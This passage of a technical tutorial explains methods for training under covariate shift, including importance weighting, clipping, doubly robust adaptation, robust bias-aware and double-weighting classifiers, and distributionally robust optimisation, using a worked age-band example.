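With the oldest band deleted, the ordinary weights would pass this test, since their effective sample size was 674. Matching averages would detect the missing band. If the bands are numbered 1 to 3, the target's average is 2.3, and no weighting of people in bands 1 and 2 can bring the average above 2. But if the middle band were missing instead, weights on the other two could reproduce the average of 2.3 exactly, and a check on averages alone would miss the gap.

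## Training with the weights without letting a few examples dominate

Weighted training multiplies each example's loss by its importance weight and picks the model with the lowest average:

$$\hat h = \arg\min_{h}\; \frac1n \sum_{i=1}^{n} w(x_i)\,\ell(h(x_i), y_i).$$

Most standard learning algorithms accept weights like these, but in large neural networks the weights often change the final model very little, as a later section explains.

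*Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (Shimodaira, 2000) shows that, with unlimited data, importance weights are the best choice if the model is misspecified and equal weights are best if it is correct. With a moderate sample, the best weights lie in between. *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation* (Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller, 2007) describes the same trade-off. Full weighting is consistent, meaning that with more data the trained model approaches the best one in its class for the target, even if no model in the class is right. But it can be unstable when data are limited.

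### The price of full weighting

Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026), in *Handling covariate shift by model averaging*, give the price as a formula. Take a linear model that predicts $\theta\cdot\psi(x)$ from a list of features $\psi(x)$, and fit it by least squares with each weight raised to a power $t$ between 0 and 1. Let $\theta_t$ be the coefficients that an infinite sample would give. Then $\sqrt{n}\,(\hat\theta_t - \theta_t)$ approaches a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance

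$$\Omega_t = \Sigma_t^{-1}\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{src}}\!\big[w^{2t}\,(b_t^2 + \sigma^2)\,\psi\psi^\top\big]\;\Sigma_t^{-1}, \qquad \Sigma_t = \mathbb{E}_{\text{src}}\big[w^{t}\,\psi\psi^\top\big],$$

where $b_t(x)$ is the gap between the truth and the fit $\theta_t\cdot\psi(x)$, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. The middle factor contains the squared weights, so a few large ones can make the covariance huge.

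In the simplest case, the model predicts one number for everyone and that model is correct, so $b_t = 0$. The variance is then $\sigma^2$ times $\mathbb{E}[w^{2t}]/\mathbb{E}[w^t]^2$, a multiplier that equals the sample size divided by the effective sample size. For the three age bands, it is 12.9 with full weights and 1 with equal weights. If all three bands had the same average outcome, full weighting would cut the effective sample size by 92% without reducing bias.

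A model with a separate parameter for each band would not have this drawback. Everyone in a band has the same weight, so the weights cancel and each parameter is just the average label in its band.

### Flattening and clipping

Flattening replaces $w$ with $w^t$, where $t = 0$ gives ERM and $t = 1$ gives full weighting. Clipping replaces $w$ with $\min(w, c)$ for some limit $c$. Kimura and Hino compare flattening with a third option, the relative ratio $w/(aw + 1 - a)$ from the section on estimating weights. A developer can estimate this ratio without first estimating an unstable $w$.

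The table shows what each option does with the 1,000 volunteers. The last column gives the chance that training picks model B, the better of the two models on the target, assuming that the models make mistakes independently and that the bands contain exactly 700, 280 and 20 people.

| Weights | Youngest | Middle | Oldest | Oldest band's share of the fit | Effective sample size | Chance of picking B |
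|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2% | 1,000 | Almost 0% |
| Exponent 0.5 | 0.53 | 1.04 | 5 | 13% | 584 | 3% |
| Clipped at 5 | 0.29 | 1.07 | 5 | 17% | 410 | 18% |
| Relative, $a = 0.1$ | 0.31 | 1.06 | 7.4 | 22% | 298 | 38% |
| Clipped at 10 | 0.29 | 1.07 | 10 | 29% | 206 | 57% |
| Full | 0.29 | 1.07 | 25 | 50% | 78 | 82% |

Flattening the weights with an exponent of 0.5 and clipping them at 5 both give each old volunteer a weight of 5. Clipping keeps the two younger bands in the right proportion, 2 to 3, while flattening still gives the youngest band too much weight. Both settings usually lead the developers to the wrong model. Model B comes out ahead on average only if the limit is above 8.75 or the exponent is above about 0.74.

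The noisiest weights give the best decision here because almost all the evidence for model B comes from the oldest band, and shrinking that band's weight discards that evidence. A developer who chose weights to maximise the effective sample size would be back to ERM.

Flattening does much better in the earlier example of fitting a line to $y = x^2$, where $w(x) = x/(1-x)$. With an exponent of 0.5 and unlimited data, the fitted slope is 1.0, halfway between the source's 0.8 and the target's 1.2. The mean squared error on the target is 0.0060, compared with 0.0167 for equal weights and 0.0033 for the best possible line. The halfway fit removes 80% of the avoidable error because that error grows with the square of the distance from the best line. The effective sample size is about 62% of the sample, whereas full weights have an infinite second moment.

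The right exponent therefore depends on the problem, and even on the sample. In 2007, Sugiyama and colleagues fitted straight lines to a curve using 150 training examples. The second moment of the weights suggests an effective sample size of only about 10. An exponent of 0.5 worked very well in the sample they plotted, but the best value changed from one sample to another. Shimodaira proposed choosing the weights with an information criterion, a score that estimates the expected loss on the target. Weighted cross-validation is the other common method, and Zhang and colleagues average over several exponents instead of choosing one. Later sections cover both.

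For clipping, a short calculation suggests a limit. If the loss lies between 0 and 1, clipping lowers the expected weighted loss by at most

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{src}}\big[\max(w - c,\, 0)\big] \;\le\; \frac{M_2}{c},$$

where $M_2$ is the second moment of the weights. The sampling noise is around $\sqrt{M_2/n}$. Setting $c = \sqrt{n M_2}$ makes the bound on the bias equal to this noise. The limit then rises with the sample size and the bias fades away. With a fixed limit or an exponent below 1, a misspecified model can stay biased however much data the developer collects.

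For 1,000 volunteers this limit is about 113, so the rule does not change the weight of 25. Clipping at 5 would cut that weight by 80%, which alone can make the estimated target loss up to 40 percentage points too low.

Developers can also keep the weights unchanged and regularise more strongly, as Sugiyama and colleagues suggest, but the model then fits the data less closely in every band.

### Normalising

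Normalising divides each weight by the average weight in the sample, and it has no setting to choose. In training it only multiplies the weighted loss by a constant, so it changes the chosen model only if the objective also contains a penalty. For example, clipping at 5 lowers the average weight to 0.6, so without normalising, a penalty tuned for weights that average 1 acts about 1.7 times as strongly as intended.

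Normalising helps more when estimating a model's error. For model A on 1,000 volunteers, it reduces the standard error from 7.1 to 5.8 percentage points, because it removes the noise caused by variation in the total weight. In exchange it adds a bias of approximately

$$-\frac1n\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{src}}\big[w^2\,(\ell - R_{\text{tgt}})\big],$$

which is about $-0.2$ points for model A and shrinks in proportion to $1/n$.

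Normalising the weights within each small random batch can seriously harm training. About half of all batches of 32 volunteers contain nobody from the oldest band, and normalising scales up the younger people's weights in those batches to make up the full total. In batches with one old volunteer, that person gets about 61% of the weight. Averaged over all batches, the oldest band's share of the weight falls from 50% to about 31%. Dividing by the average weight of the whole training set avoids this.

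### Resampling by rejection

Rejection sampling turns a weighted sample into an ordinary one, which is useful for learning algorithms that don't accept weights. The developer keeps each example with probability

$$P(\text{keep } x) = \frac{w(x)}{w_{\max}},$$

where $w_{\max}$ is the largest possible weight, and trains on what remains without weights. Zadrozny recommends a method of this kind called costing. If the weights are right, the kept examples have exactly the target distribution, so resampling adds no bias.

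It discards a lot of data. Of the 1,000 volunteers, the developer would keep about 8 from the youngest band, 12 from the middle one and all 20 from the oldest. That leaves 40 examples, about half the effective sample size from weighting all 1,000. Repeating the draw and averaging the resulting models recovers some of the loss, but every draw contains the same 20 people from the oldest band.

To keep more examples, the developer has to lower $w_{\max}$. If the developer sets it to 5 and always keeps volunteers whose weights are above 5, about 120 volunteers remain, and 17% of them are old. This is equivalent to clipping the weights at 5, so it has the same bias.

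An alternative is to draw 1,000 examples with replacement, in proportion to their weights. The new dataset looks large, but half of it would be copies of the 20 old volunteers, each appearing about 25 times. Copies of the same person can also end up in both the training and validation sets, which makes an overfitted model look accurate.

### When kernel regression needs no weights

An earlier section mentioned that unweighted kernel methods can be optimal when the importance weights have an upper limit. Ma, Pathak and Wainwright (2022), in *Optimally tackling covariate shift in RKHS-based nonparametric regression*, work out the details for kernel ridge regression with the penalty $\lambda\lVert f\rVert^2$. They assume that the true function $f^*$ belongs to the kernel's class. If no importance weight exceeds $B$, then with high probability the unweighted fit satisfies

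$$\lVert \hat f - f^*\rVert_{\text{tgt}}^2 \;\le\; \underbrace{4\lambda B\,\lVert f^*\rVert^2}_{\text{bias}} \;+\; \underbrace{80\,\sigma^2 B\,\frac{\log n}{n} \sum_j \frac{\mu_j}{\mu_j + \lambda B}}_{\text{noise}},$$

where the $\mu_j$ are the kernel's eigenvalues, which fall faster for smoother classes of functions.

The best penalty is weaker when $B$ is larger. If the eigenvalues fall as $1/j^2$, the best $\lambda$ is proportional to $B^{-1/3}$ and the error scales as $(B/n)^{2/3}$, ignoring logarithms. With a largest weight of 25, the best penalty is about a third of the usual one, and 1,000 volunteers give the same error bound as 40 would if the largest weight were 1. Ma and colleagues also prove that, for the worst pair of distributions with weights up to $B$, no method can improve on this rate by more than a logarithmic factor.

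So the developer needs only an upper limit on the weights. But a penalty tuned on held-out source data will tend to be too strong, because that tuning suits the case $B = 1$.

The form of the regularisation matters too. Suppose the developer replaces the penalty with a hard limit, and picks the best-fitting function whose norm is no larger than the true function's. Without a shift, this works as well as the penalty. Under covariate shift, Ma and colleagues construct cases where its error is at least a constant times $B^3/n^2$. If $B$ grows as $n^{2/3}$, this error stays above a positive constant, while the error of the penalised fit shrinks as $n^{-2/9}$. In their simulations, the norm of the penalised fit grew with $B$, so a hard limit at the true function's norm would have excluded the good fits. Their proof concerns the fit with the hard limit, not unweighted ridge regression, although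 Ge and colleagues cite it as proof that ERM is suboptimal for kernel methods.

When the weights have no upper limit, the bound above becomes infinite. If their second moment $M_2$ is finite, Ma and colleagues show that ridge regression with importance weights clipped at $\sqrt{nM_2}$ still achieves nearly the best possible rate, with $M_2$ in place of $B$. Their argument for the unweighted ridge fit no longer works in this case, but they do not prove that the fit itself fails. Their guarantee for clipped weights also assumes that the developer knows the true weights and that the kernel's eigenfunctions are bounded.

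### Doubly robust adaptation

Doubly robust adaptation adds a second model that can make up for errors in the weights. The developer first trains a pilot model $g$ to predict the label and estimates the weights $\hat w$. The final model $h$ then minimises

$$\frac{1}{n_{\text{src}}}\sum_i \hat w(x_i)\Big[\big(y_i - h(x_i)\big)^2 - \big(g(x_i) - h(x_i)\big)^2\Big] \;+\; \frac{1}{n_{\text{tgt}}}\sum_j \big(g(x_j^{\text{tgt}}) - h(x_j^{\text{tgt}})\big)^2.$$

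The last term fits $h$ to the pilot's predictions on unlabelled target inputs. The first uses the labelled source data to correct the pilot's mistakes. Write $f(x)$ for the true average label at $x$. If the developer estimates $g$ and $\hat w$ from separate data, the expected value of this objective differs from the target loss by

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{src}}\big[(\hat w - w)\,(f - g)\,(f + g - 2h)\big]$$

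plus a constant that does not depend on $h$. The difference vanishes if either the weights or the pilot is exactly right.

Suppose patients in the three bands spend an average of 1, 2 and 8 days in hospital, and the health service wants one average for the whole target population. That average is $0.2 \times 1 + 0.3 \times 2 + 0.5 \times 8 = 4.8$ days. For a model that predicts a single number, the method takes the pilot's average prediction over the target and adds the weighted average of the pilot's errors on the source.

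| Method | Pilot correct in every band | Pilot predicts 5 days for the oldest band |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot alone | 4.8 | 3.3 |
| Doubly robust, true weights | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Doubly robust, weights clipped at 5 | 4.8 | 3.6 |

Weighted least squares with the same clipped weights and no pilot gives 2.7 days. Even with a bad pilot, the doubly robust estimate is better than either component alone, but it is still wrong when both components are wrong.

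*Learning bounds for doubly-robust covariate shift adaptation* (Lee and Ma, 2025) proves guarantees for finite samples. Its first theorem bounds the extra target loss by four times the product of two root-mean-square errors over the source, one for the weights and one for the pilot, plus terms that shrink as $1/\sqrt n$ for suitable model classes. In the hospital example those two errors are 2.8 and 0.42, and their product, 1.2, equals the shortfall in the last row of the table. Multiplying the errors helps when both the weights and the pilot improve slowly with more data. If each error shrinks as $n^{-0.3}$, the product shrinks as $n^{-0.6}$, which is faster than the $1/\sqrt n$ terms, so it doesn't slow the method down.

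The theorem requires outcomes, pilot predictions and estimated weights to be bounded. The constants in its bound on the extra loss grow with the limit on the weights. With a limit of 25, 1,000 volunteers, 2,000 target inputs and 95% confidence, one term of the bound is about 48, although the extra loss can't exceed 4 on the theorem's scale. Getting that term below 4 takes about 200,000 examples from each distribution.

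The theorem also requires the final model class to contain the true relation. In that case, Ge and colleagues found that ordinary unweighted training is already nearly optimal for models with a fixed number of parameters. The cancellation also works for misspecified models, as the single-number example shows, but the theorem's guarantee does not cover them.

In a second theorem, for well-specified models with a fixed number of parameters, Lee and Ma give a faster rate of $1/n$ and state that it holds however inaccurate the pilot and the weights are. This cannot be true in general, because at least one of the two has to become accurate. For example, a final model with a separate parameter for each band can represent the truth, but with the bad pilot and the clipped weights from the table, it converges to $5 + 0.2 \times (8 - 5) = 5.6$ days for the oldest band instead of 8 as the data grows.

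### Signs that a few examples dominate

The easiest check is to sort the weights before training and calculate what share of the total belongs to the heaviest examples. Among the volunteers, 2% of the people have half of the weight.

Computing the effective sample size on growing subsets of the data also helps show whether the weights have a finite second moment. If they do, the effective sample size should settle at a steady fraction of the sample; otherwise the fraction keeps falling. In the line-fitting example, the fraction would drop from roughly a quarter with 1,000 examples to roughly a tenth with a million, as larger weights appear.

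When a model is trained in batches, the loss will jump whenever a batch contains an example with a large weight. In a batch of 32 volunteers, the average weight is about 0.5 with nobody from the oldest band, 1.3 with one such person and 2.0 with two. Plotting each batch's average weight next to its loss shows whether the two jump together. A smaller learning rate may smooth the loss curve, but the fit will still depend on the same 20 people.

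If the weighted error is much lower on the training set than on held-out source data, but the unweighted error is similar on both, the model has probably memorised the heaviest examples. Retraining without a few of those examples tests this more directly, especially if the developer compares the two models' predictions on target inputs that resemble the ones left out.

Finally, the developer can train with several clipping limits. In the three-band example, the preferred model switches from A to B as the limit passes 8.75. When the choice of model depends on the limit, collecting labels for more old patients will help more than further tuning.

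## Minimax training when the target inputs are known but their labels are not

An importance-weighted model can be very confident about patients in the oldest band, even though it was trained on only 20 of them. In *Robust Classification Under Sample Selection Bias* (2014), Liu and Ziebart proposed a "robust bias-aware" classifier, which is less confident where the source has little data. The method assumes covariate shift and needs the ratio of source to target density at each input, which is one over the importance weight.

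### The game

The classifier is the solution of a game. A learner chooses label probabilities $\hat P(y \mid x)$ for every input, then an opponent chooses the label probabilities $Q(y \mid x)$ that generate the labels. The opponent tries to make the learner's log loss on the target as large as possible. But $Q$ has to reproduce certain statistics of the labelled source data, such as the share of volunteers who needed no hospital care. Write $f(x,y)$ for the list of statistics and $c$ for their averages over the source:

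$$\min_{\hat P}\;\max_{Q}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{tgt}}\Big[-\sum_y Q(y \mid x)\log \hat P(y \mid x)\Big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\text{src}}\Big[\sum_y Q(y \mid x)\,f(x,y)\Big] = c.$$

The same $Q$ appears in both averages because of covariate shift. This is why source statistics restrict what can happen on the target.

The loss is linear in $Q$ and convex in $\hat P$, so the order of play does not change the value of this game, and we can assume the opponent goes first. The learner's best reply is to copy $Q$, because average log loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities are the true ones. The remaining loss is the entropy of $Q$, a measure of how uncertain the label is. The opponent therefore picks the label probabilities with the highest average entropy on the target among those that match the source statistics, and the learner predicts those same probabilities.

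To find them, attach a multiplier $\theta$ to the statistics and set the derivative with respect to each label's probability to zero:

$$
\begin{aligned}
p_{\text{tgt}}(x)\big(-\log \hat P(y \mid x) - 1\big) + p_{\text{src}}(x)\;\theta\cdot f(x,y) &= \text{a term that does not depend on } y, \\
\text{so}\qquad \hat P(y \mid x) &= \frac{\exp\big(r(x)\,\theta\cdot f(x,y)\big)}{\sum_{y'}\exp\big(r(x)\,\theta\cdot f(x,y')\big)}, \qquad r(x) = \frac{p_{\text{src}}(x)}{p_{\text{tgt}}(x)}.
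\end{aligned}
$$

This is logistic regression with the scores multiplied by $r(x)$. A confident prediction at an input lowers the entropy in proportion to the target density there, and helps match the statistics in proportion to the source density. Confidence therefore helps match the statistics with the least loss of entropy where the source is dense and the target is sparse.

### Fitting it without target labels

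The best $\theta$ maximises the log-likelihood of the target labels, which nobody has. The gradient doesn't need them, though, because multiplying the target density by $r(x)$ gives the source density:

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{tgt}}\big[\log \hat P(y \mid x)\big] = c - \mathbb{E}_{\text{src}}\Big[\sum_y \hat P(y \mid x)\,f(x,y)\Big].$$

The algorithm repeats a few steps:

1. Start with $\theta = 0$, which gives all labels the same probability.
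2. Compute $\hat P$ at every source input, using the density ratios.
3. Average the statistics that these probabilities imply over the source inputs.
4. Move $\theta$ in the direction of the gap between $c$ and that average, and return to step 2 until the gap is close to zero.

The problem is convex, so with suitable step sizes the algorithm reaches the global optimum. Since $c$ comes from a finite sample, the developer allows a small mismatch, which adds a penalty on the size of $\theta$.

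Suppose 95.2% of the app's volunteers needed no hospital care, and this share is the only statistic. $\theta$ is then the difference in score between "no care" and "care". At $\theta = 0$, the model predicts a 50% chance of "no care" for everyone. Its average prediction over the volunteers is 89.1% at $\theta = 1$ and 95.2% at $\theta = 2$. The algorithm stops at $\theta = 2$ because the average matches the observed share.

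| | Youngest | Middle | Oldest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source density ÷ target density | 3.5 | 0.93 | 0.04 |
| Score difference after scaling | 7 | 1.87 | 0.08 |
| Predicted probability of "no care" | 0.999 | 0.87 | 0.52 |

The classifier's predicted probabilities are close to 0 or 1 for young people, who make up a fifth of the target, and close to 0.5 for the oldest band, which makes up half of it.

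### A guaranteed loss, and what it costs

In exchange, the developer knows the target loss in advance. Substituting the formula for $\hat P$ into the log loss gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{tgt}}\big[-\log \hat P(y \mid x)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{tgt}}\big[\log Z(x)\big] - \theta\cdot c,$$

where $Z(x)$ is the denominator in that formula. The true labels enter only through $c$. If the statistics and density ratios are exact, the loss is therefore the same for every set of label probabilities that matches the statistics.

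The table compares two possibilities that a developer who records only the overall share cannot tell apart. It gives the target log loss in bits with unlimited data. Predicting 50% for everyone gives a loss of 1. Logistic regression has only an intercept here, so it also uses only the overall share.

| True share needing no care | Logistic regression | Importance-weighted logistic regression | Robust, one statistic | Robust, one statistic per band |
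|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% in every band | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.67 | 0.28 |
| 96% in the younger bands, 50% in the oldest | 1.23 | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.62 |

In the first case, the robust classifier performs much worse than it could have because it guards against a danger that did not exist. In the second, plain logistic regression does worse than guessing.

The last column shows how much the results depend on the choice of statistics. With a separate statistic for each band, the classifier has to reproduce each band's share, so the density ratios cancel and the pessimism disappears. Liu and Ziebart advise choosing statistics that prevent the model from being confident only away from the target. But rare regions remain difficult. The classifier can predict 95% in the oldest band only if that band's multiplier is about 75, because the density ratio scales it down by a factor of 25. A penalty on $\theta$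 will usually keep the multiplier much smaller, and the band's statistic comes from only 20 people.

The method does not need full support. If nobody in the oldest band had signed up, $r$ would be zero there and the prediction would be exactly 50%, close to the 52% above. A weighted model might still make confident predictions there. A prediction of 50% carries no information about the label, so it doesn't contradict the impossibility theorems.

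However, the target's support must include the source's, because the ratio becomes infinite at inputs that the source contains and the target lacks. Errors in the smallest importance weights matter little in weighted training but are dangerous here, because large ratios make the classifier overconfident. For example, halving the youngest band's weight from 0.29 to 0.14 doubles its ratio. With the same $\theta$, the predicted chance that a young person needs care falls from about one in 1,000 to less than one in a million.

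With many inputs, the predictions can become useless. In the earlier example with 100 normal inputs that each shift by half a standard deviation, the median density ratio over the target is 0.000004. A score difference of 2 then moves the prediction for a typical target patient away from 50% by less than a thousandth of a percentage point.

The ratio also never changes which label scores highest, because it multiplies all the scores at an input by the same positive number. Robust training can therefore improve accuracy only by finding a better $\theta$.

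### Importance weighting as a special case

Liu and Ziebart prove that importance weighting solves the same game under a stronger assumption. Replace the constraint with

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{tgt}}\Big[\sum_y Q(y \mid x)\,f(x,y)\Big] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{src}}\big[w(x)\,f(x,y)\big],$$

where the right-hand side is the weighted average of the statistics in the source sample. The constraint and the loss now both average over the target, so the ratio in the exponent becomes 1. The solution is ordinary logistic regression with the parameters that minimise the weighted log loss.

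The method assumes that the weighted source statistics describe the target accurately, which can fail in a small sample even with full support. With 1,000 volunteers and the same 95.2% share in every band, the standard error is 0.7 percentage points for the unweighted share and 2.4 for the weighted share.

A developer can also choose something in between. *Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views* (Liu and Ziebart, 2017) introduces a "generalization distribution" $p_{\text{gen}}$ and assumes that the source statistics carry over to it. The training examples get weights $p_{\text{gen}}/p_{\text{src}}$, and the ratio in the exponent becomes $p_{\text{gen}}/p_{\text{tgt}}$. If $p_{\text{gen}}$ is an equal mixture of source and target, the largest weight in the three-band example falls from 25 to 13. A score difference of 2 then gives a probability of 0.74 in the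 oldest band, between the robust classifier's 0.52 and logistic regression's 0.88. In the paper's synthetic example, an intermediate choice had the lowest target loss, but finding the right one without target labels is a separate problem.

The method in the 2017 paper also lets the developer make this assumption for some groups of inputs and not others. One test used documents in two languages, with one language the same in source and target and the other different. Guessing among the six topics scores 2.58 bits. The original robust classifier scored between 2.38 and 2.54 on four language combinations, barely better than guessing. Treating the languages separately lowered this to between 1.69 and 1.96. Importance weighting scored between 6.2 and 10.4.

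### Tests of the robust classifier

Liu and Ziebart first tested the robust classifier in 2014 on four datasets with two possible labels: Mushroom, Car, Tic-tac-toe and Nursery. From each dataset, they drew 50 biased source samples, using random selection probabilities that depended only on the inputs, and 50 unbiased target samples. They compared the classifier with plain and importance-weighted logistic regression.

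On all four datasets, the robust classifier's average log loss was significantly below 1 bit, the loss from guessing. On Mushroom, Car and Tic-tac-toe, both alternatives were significantly worse than guessing, even with heavy regularisation. On Nursery, the patterns that logistic regression learned from the source also held in the target, and both alternatives beat the robust classifier, as in the first row of the earlier table.

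Any of the three methods can reach a loss of 1 bit with enough regularisation, so beating it is a modest result. The researchers also built their density estimates partly from the selection probabilities they had used to create the bias, and they limited the size of the ratios. A developer would rarely know those probabilities.

In *Kernel Robust Bias-Aware Prediction under Covariate Shift*, Liu, Fathony and Ziebart (2017) use kernels to match many more statistics. They prove that the target loss approaches the best possible as the amount of data grows, if the kernel is rich enough, the source density is positive everywhere and the density ratios are accurate. They leave inaccurate ratios to future work. The table shows target log loss in bits on five of their six datasets.

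| Dataset | Guessing | Robust | Robust with kernel | Weighted | Weighted with kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | 2.00 | 1.94 | 1.92 | 4.94 | 87.69 |
| Segment | 2.81 | 2.55 | 2.53 | 4.01 | 83.75 |
| Abalone | 1.58 | 1.59 | 1.58 | 2.09 | 6.91 |
| Handwritten 7 or 9 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| Handwritten 3 or 8 | 1.00 | 0.48 | 0.39 | 0.60 | 0.41 |

The weighted models fail badly on the first three, but the robust ones learn very little and do no better than guessing on Abalone. The comparison also puts weighting at a disadvantage. For Vehicle and Segment, the researchers split the data at the mean of one variable and took the source from one side and the target from the other, so most or all of the target fell outside the source's support. On the digits, where they shifted the target by adding noise to the images, the kernel versions of the two methods perform similarly.

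Log loss sets no upper limit on the penalty for a confident mistake, which favours cautious methods. The 2017 paper on general losses therefore also tested a version of the game that minimises the error rate. This version's average accuracy was 1.2 to 4.6 percentage points higher than that of the same kind of classifier trained without correcting for the shift. It also beat a weighted support vector machine on all four datasets, but the weights may have had no effect, because the weighted and unweighted machines had the same average accuracy to three decimal places. A later section covers an independent test of the robust classifier.

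### Double weighting

Importance weights can be huge where the source is sparse, and the robust classifier's density ratios can be huge where the target is. Segovia-Martín, Mazuelas and Liu (2023), in *Double-Weighting for Covariate Shift Adaptation*, use both and limit them together:

$$\beta(x) = \min\big(w(x),\, C\big) \;\text{ for training examples}, \qquad \alpha(x) = \min\big(C/w(x),\, 1\big) \;\text{ for target inputs}.$$

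The training weight $\beta$ is the importance weight clipped at $C$. The factor $\alpha$ compensates for the bias that clipping causes, because $\alpha\,p_{\text{tgt}} = \beta\,p_{\text{src}}$ at every input. The $\beta$-weighted source statistics are therefore unbiased estimates of the $\alpha$-weighted target statistics, even if neither distribution covers the other.

Their classifier is a minimax risk classifier, which minimises the worst expected loss over a set of distributions. The set contains every distribution that matches the target's input distribution and whose $\alpha$-weighted statistics lie within a tolerance of the source estimates. For log loss, the solution has the same form as before, with $\alpha(x)$ in place of $r(x)$. The next table shows the predictions for the three bands, in order of age, when the score difference is 2.

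| Limit $C$ | Training weights $\beta$ | Target factors $\alpha$ | Predicted probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.29, 1.07, 25 | 1, 1, 1 | 0.88, 0.88, 0.88 |
| 10 | 0.29, 1.07, 10 | 1, 1, 0.4 | 0.88, 0.88, 0.69 |
| 5 | 0.29, 1.07, 5 | 1, 1, 0.2 | 0.88, 0.88, 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.29, 1, 1 | 1, 0.93, 0.04 | 0.88, 0.87, 0.52 |

A limit of 25 or more gives importance weighting, and a limit below 0.29 gives the robust classifier with its parameters on a different scale. A limit between these values gives cautious predictions for the oldest band without making those for the youngest overconfident, because $\alpha$ never exceeds 1.

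The generalisation bound contains the largest training weight, so dividing that weight by $\sqrt D$ has the same effect on the bound as collecting $D$ times as much data. A limit of 5 gives $D = 25$. The effective sample size formula suggests a smaller gain, from 78 to 410, or about five times. Either way, the extra precision applies to an easier problem, because the bound measures the distance to the best minimax loss achievable with the chosen $\alpha$, and that loss can rise as the predictions become more cautious.

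In practice, the developer finds both sets of weights with a quadratic programme that extends kernel mean matching. The programme brings the $\beta$-weighted source sample close to the $\alpha$-weighted target sample and stops $\alpha$ from falling too far below 1. When $D = 1$, it reduces to ordinary kernel mean matching.

The developer then picks the $D$ with the lowest minimax loss, which requires no target labels. That loss is an upper bound on the target loss only if the tolerance is at least as large as the error in the estimated statistics. Segovia-Martín and colleagues instead use the smallest tolerance that leaves at least one distribution in the set, so the bound is approximate. Their selection still came within two percentage points of the best fixed $D$ in all 21 tests. Setting $D = 100$ every time did at least as well when training with the 0-1 loss, which counts mistakes.

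They created 16 of the 21 tests by biasing both the training and the test samples of four datasets. In the other five, the task is to classify newsgroup posts by topic, with older posts for training and newer ones for testing. At least one version of double weighting had the lowest error, or tied for it, in 17 of the 21 tests. The table shows error rates in six of the tests for the version trained with the 0-1 loss. "Relative ratio" means importance weighting with the relative ratio from earlier sections.

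| Test | Relative ratio | Kernel mean matching | Minimax, $D=1$ | Minimax, double weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood, biased on main component | 29% | 30% | 32% | 28% |
| Breast cancer, biased on feature 2 | 6% | 6% | 6% | 4% |
| Haberman, biased on feature 1 | 31% | 34% | 39% | 28% |
| Ringnorm, biased on main component | 25% | 28% | 30% | 27% |
| Posts on computing or science | 41% | 40% | 25% | 22% |
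| Posts on computing or politics and religion | 37% | 34% | 17% | 11% |

The biggest improvements are on the newsgroups, but most of them already appear at $D=1$, where the second set of weights has no effect. The minimax training must be responsible for these, perhaps because its penalty works better with 1,000 word features. In the Haberman test, however, the gain over $D=1$ comes from double weighting.

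Outside the newsgroups, the relative ratio was never more than three points behind and was sometimes ahead. On Blood and Haberman, every method had a higher error than the roughly 24% you would get on the full dataset by always predicting the more common label, though the biased test samples may have had a different mix of labels. The artificial shifts also seem mild. If the selection probabilities were 0.7 and 0.3 on one side of the median and the reverse on the other, no true weight exceeded 2.3. The real-data results are therefore weak evidence about how the methods handle weights of 25 or missing support.

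### Successors

*A Unified View of Double-Weighting for Marginal Distribution Shift* (Segovia-Martín, Mazuelas and Liu, 2025) extends the method to shifts in the label proportions and to training data from several sources. Each source gets its own weights at each input, so data from a hospital with many old patients can count for more in the oldest age band than in the youngest.

*Statistical Analysis of Conditional Group Distributionally Robust Optimization with Cross-Entropy Loss* (2025) restricts the opponent to mixtures of the label probabilities found in the different sources. Its analysis of covariate shift assumes that the importance weights lie between two positive constants, which rules out missing support.

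*Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-Source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, a submission to a 2026 conference, applies the same idea to a single source by drawing random subsamples and treating each as a separate source. The method estimates label probabilities from each subsample, and the opponent chooses how to mix them. The opponent can also move the target inputs a short distance, to allow for a small target sample. The method outperformed existing ones on digit recognition and on images with misleading backgrounds, most clearly when target data were scarce.

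Limiting the opponent to mixtures makes the predictions more informative than the robust classifier's 52%, but it weakens the protection. If every subsample's model extrapolates from younger volunteers and gives the oldest patients a 5% to 10% chance of needing care, no mixture can reach 50%, even if that is the true risk. The original game allows a 50% risk because almost any labels in the oldest band are compatible with the source statistics.

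Under covariate shift, *Domain Adaptation with Target Information via Doubly-Anchored Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) goes further and takes the label probabilities from the source as given. Its opponent changes the distribution of the inputs instead, and the unlabelled target sample limits how far that distribution can move.

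## Minimax training when the target distribution is unknown

The classifiers in the previous section need unlabelled inputs from the target, which a developer may not have. Suppose the health service shares its model with other regions and knows nothing about the ages of their patients. It can still state which target distributions seem possible and choose the model with the smallest worst-case loss over that set:

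$$\min_{h}\;\max_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}}\; \mathbb{E}_{Q}\big[\ell(h(x),y)\big].$$

This is distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), and $\mathcal{Q}$ is the uncertainty set. The game is the same as in the previous section, except that the opponent now picks the whole target distribution $Q$, not just its labels.

Let $\mathcal{Q}$ contain every possible mix of the three age bands. The opponent puts every patient in the band where the model has the highest error, which is the oldest band for both models. Model A's error there is 40% and model B's is 20%, so minimax training picks B. That is the right choice for the target used so far, where half the patients are in the oldest band. But in a region where the shares are 50%, 40% and 10%, model A's error is 10.5% and model B's is 15.5%. Minimax training picks B regardless of how likely each kind of region is, although B is certain to be better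 only when the oldest band makes up more than a third of the target, and A is always better when it makes up less than a fifth.

### What the opponent may choose

The common uncertainty sets differ in how much freedom the opponent has. The last column shows how large each set must be to contain the original target, whose shares are 20%, 30% and 50%.

| Set | What the opponent may do | Size needed in the three-band example |
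|---|---|---|
| Bounded reweightings | Give each example any weight up to $B$, with an average of 1 | $B = 25$ |
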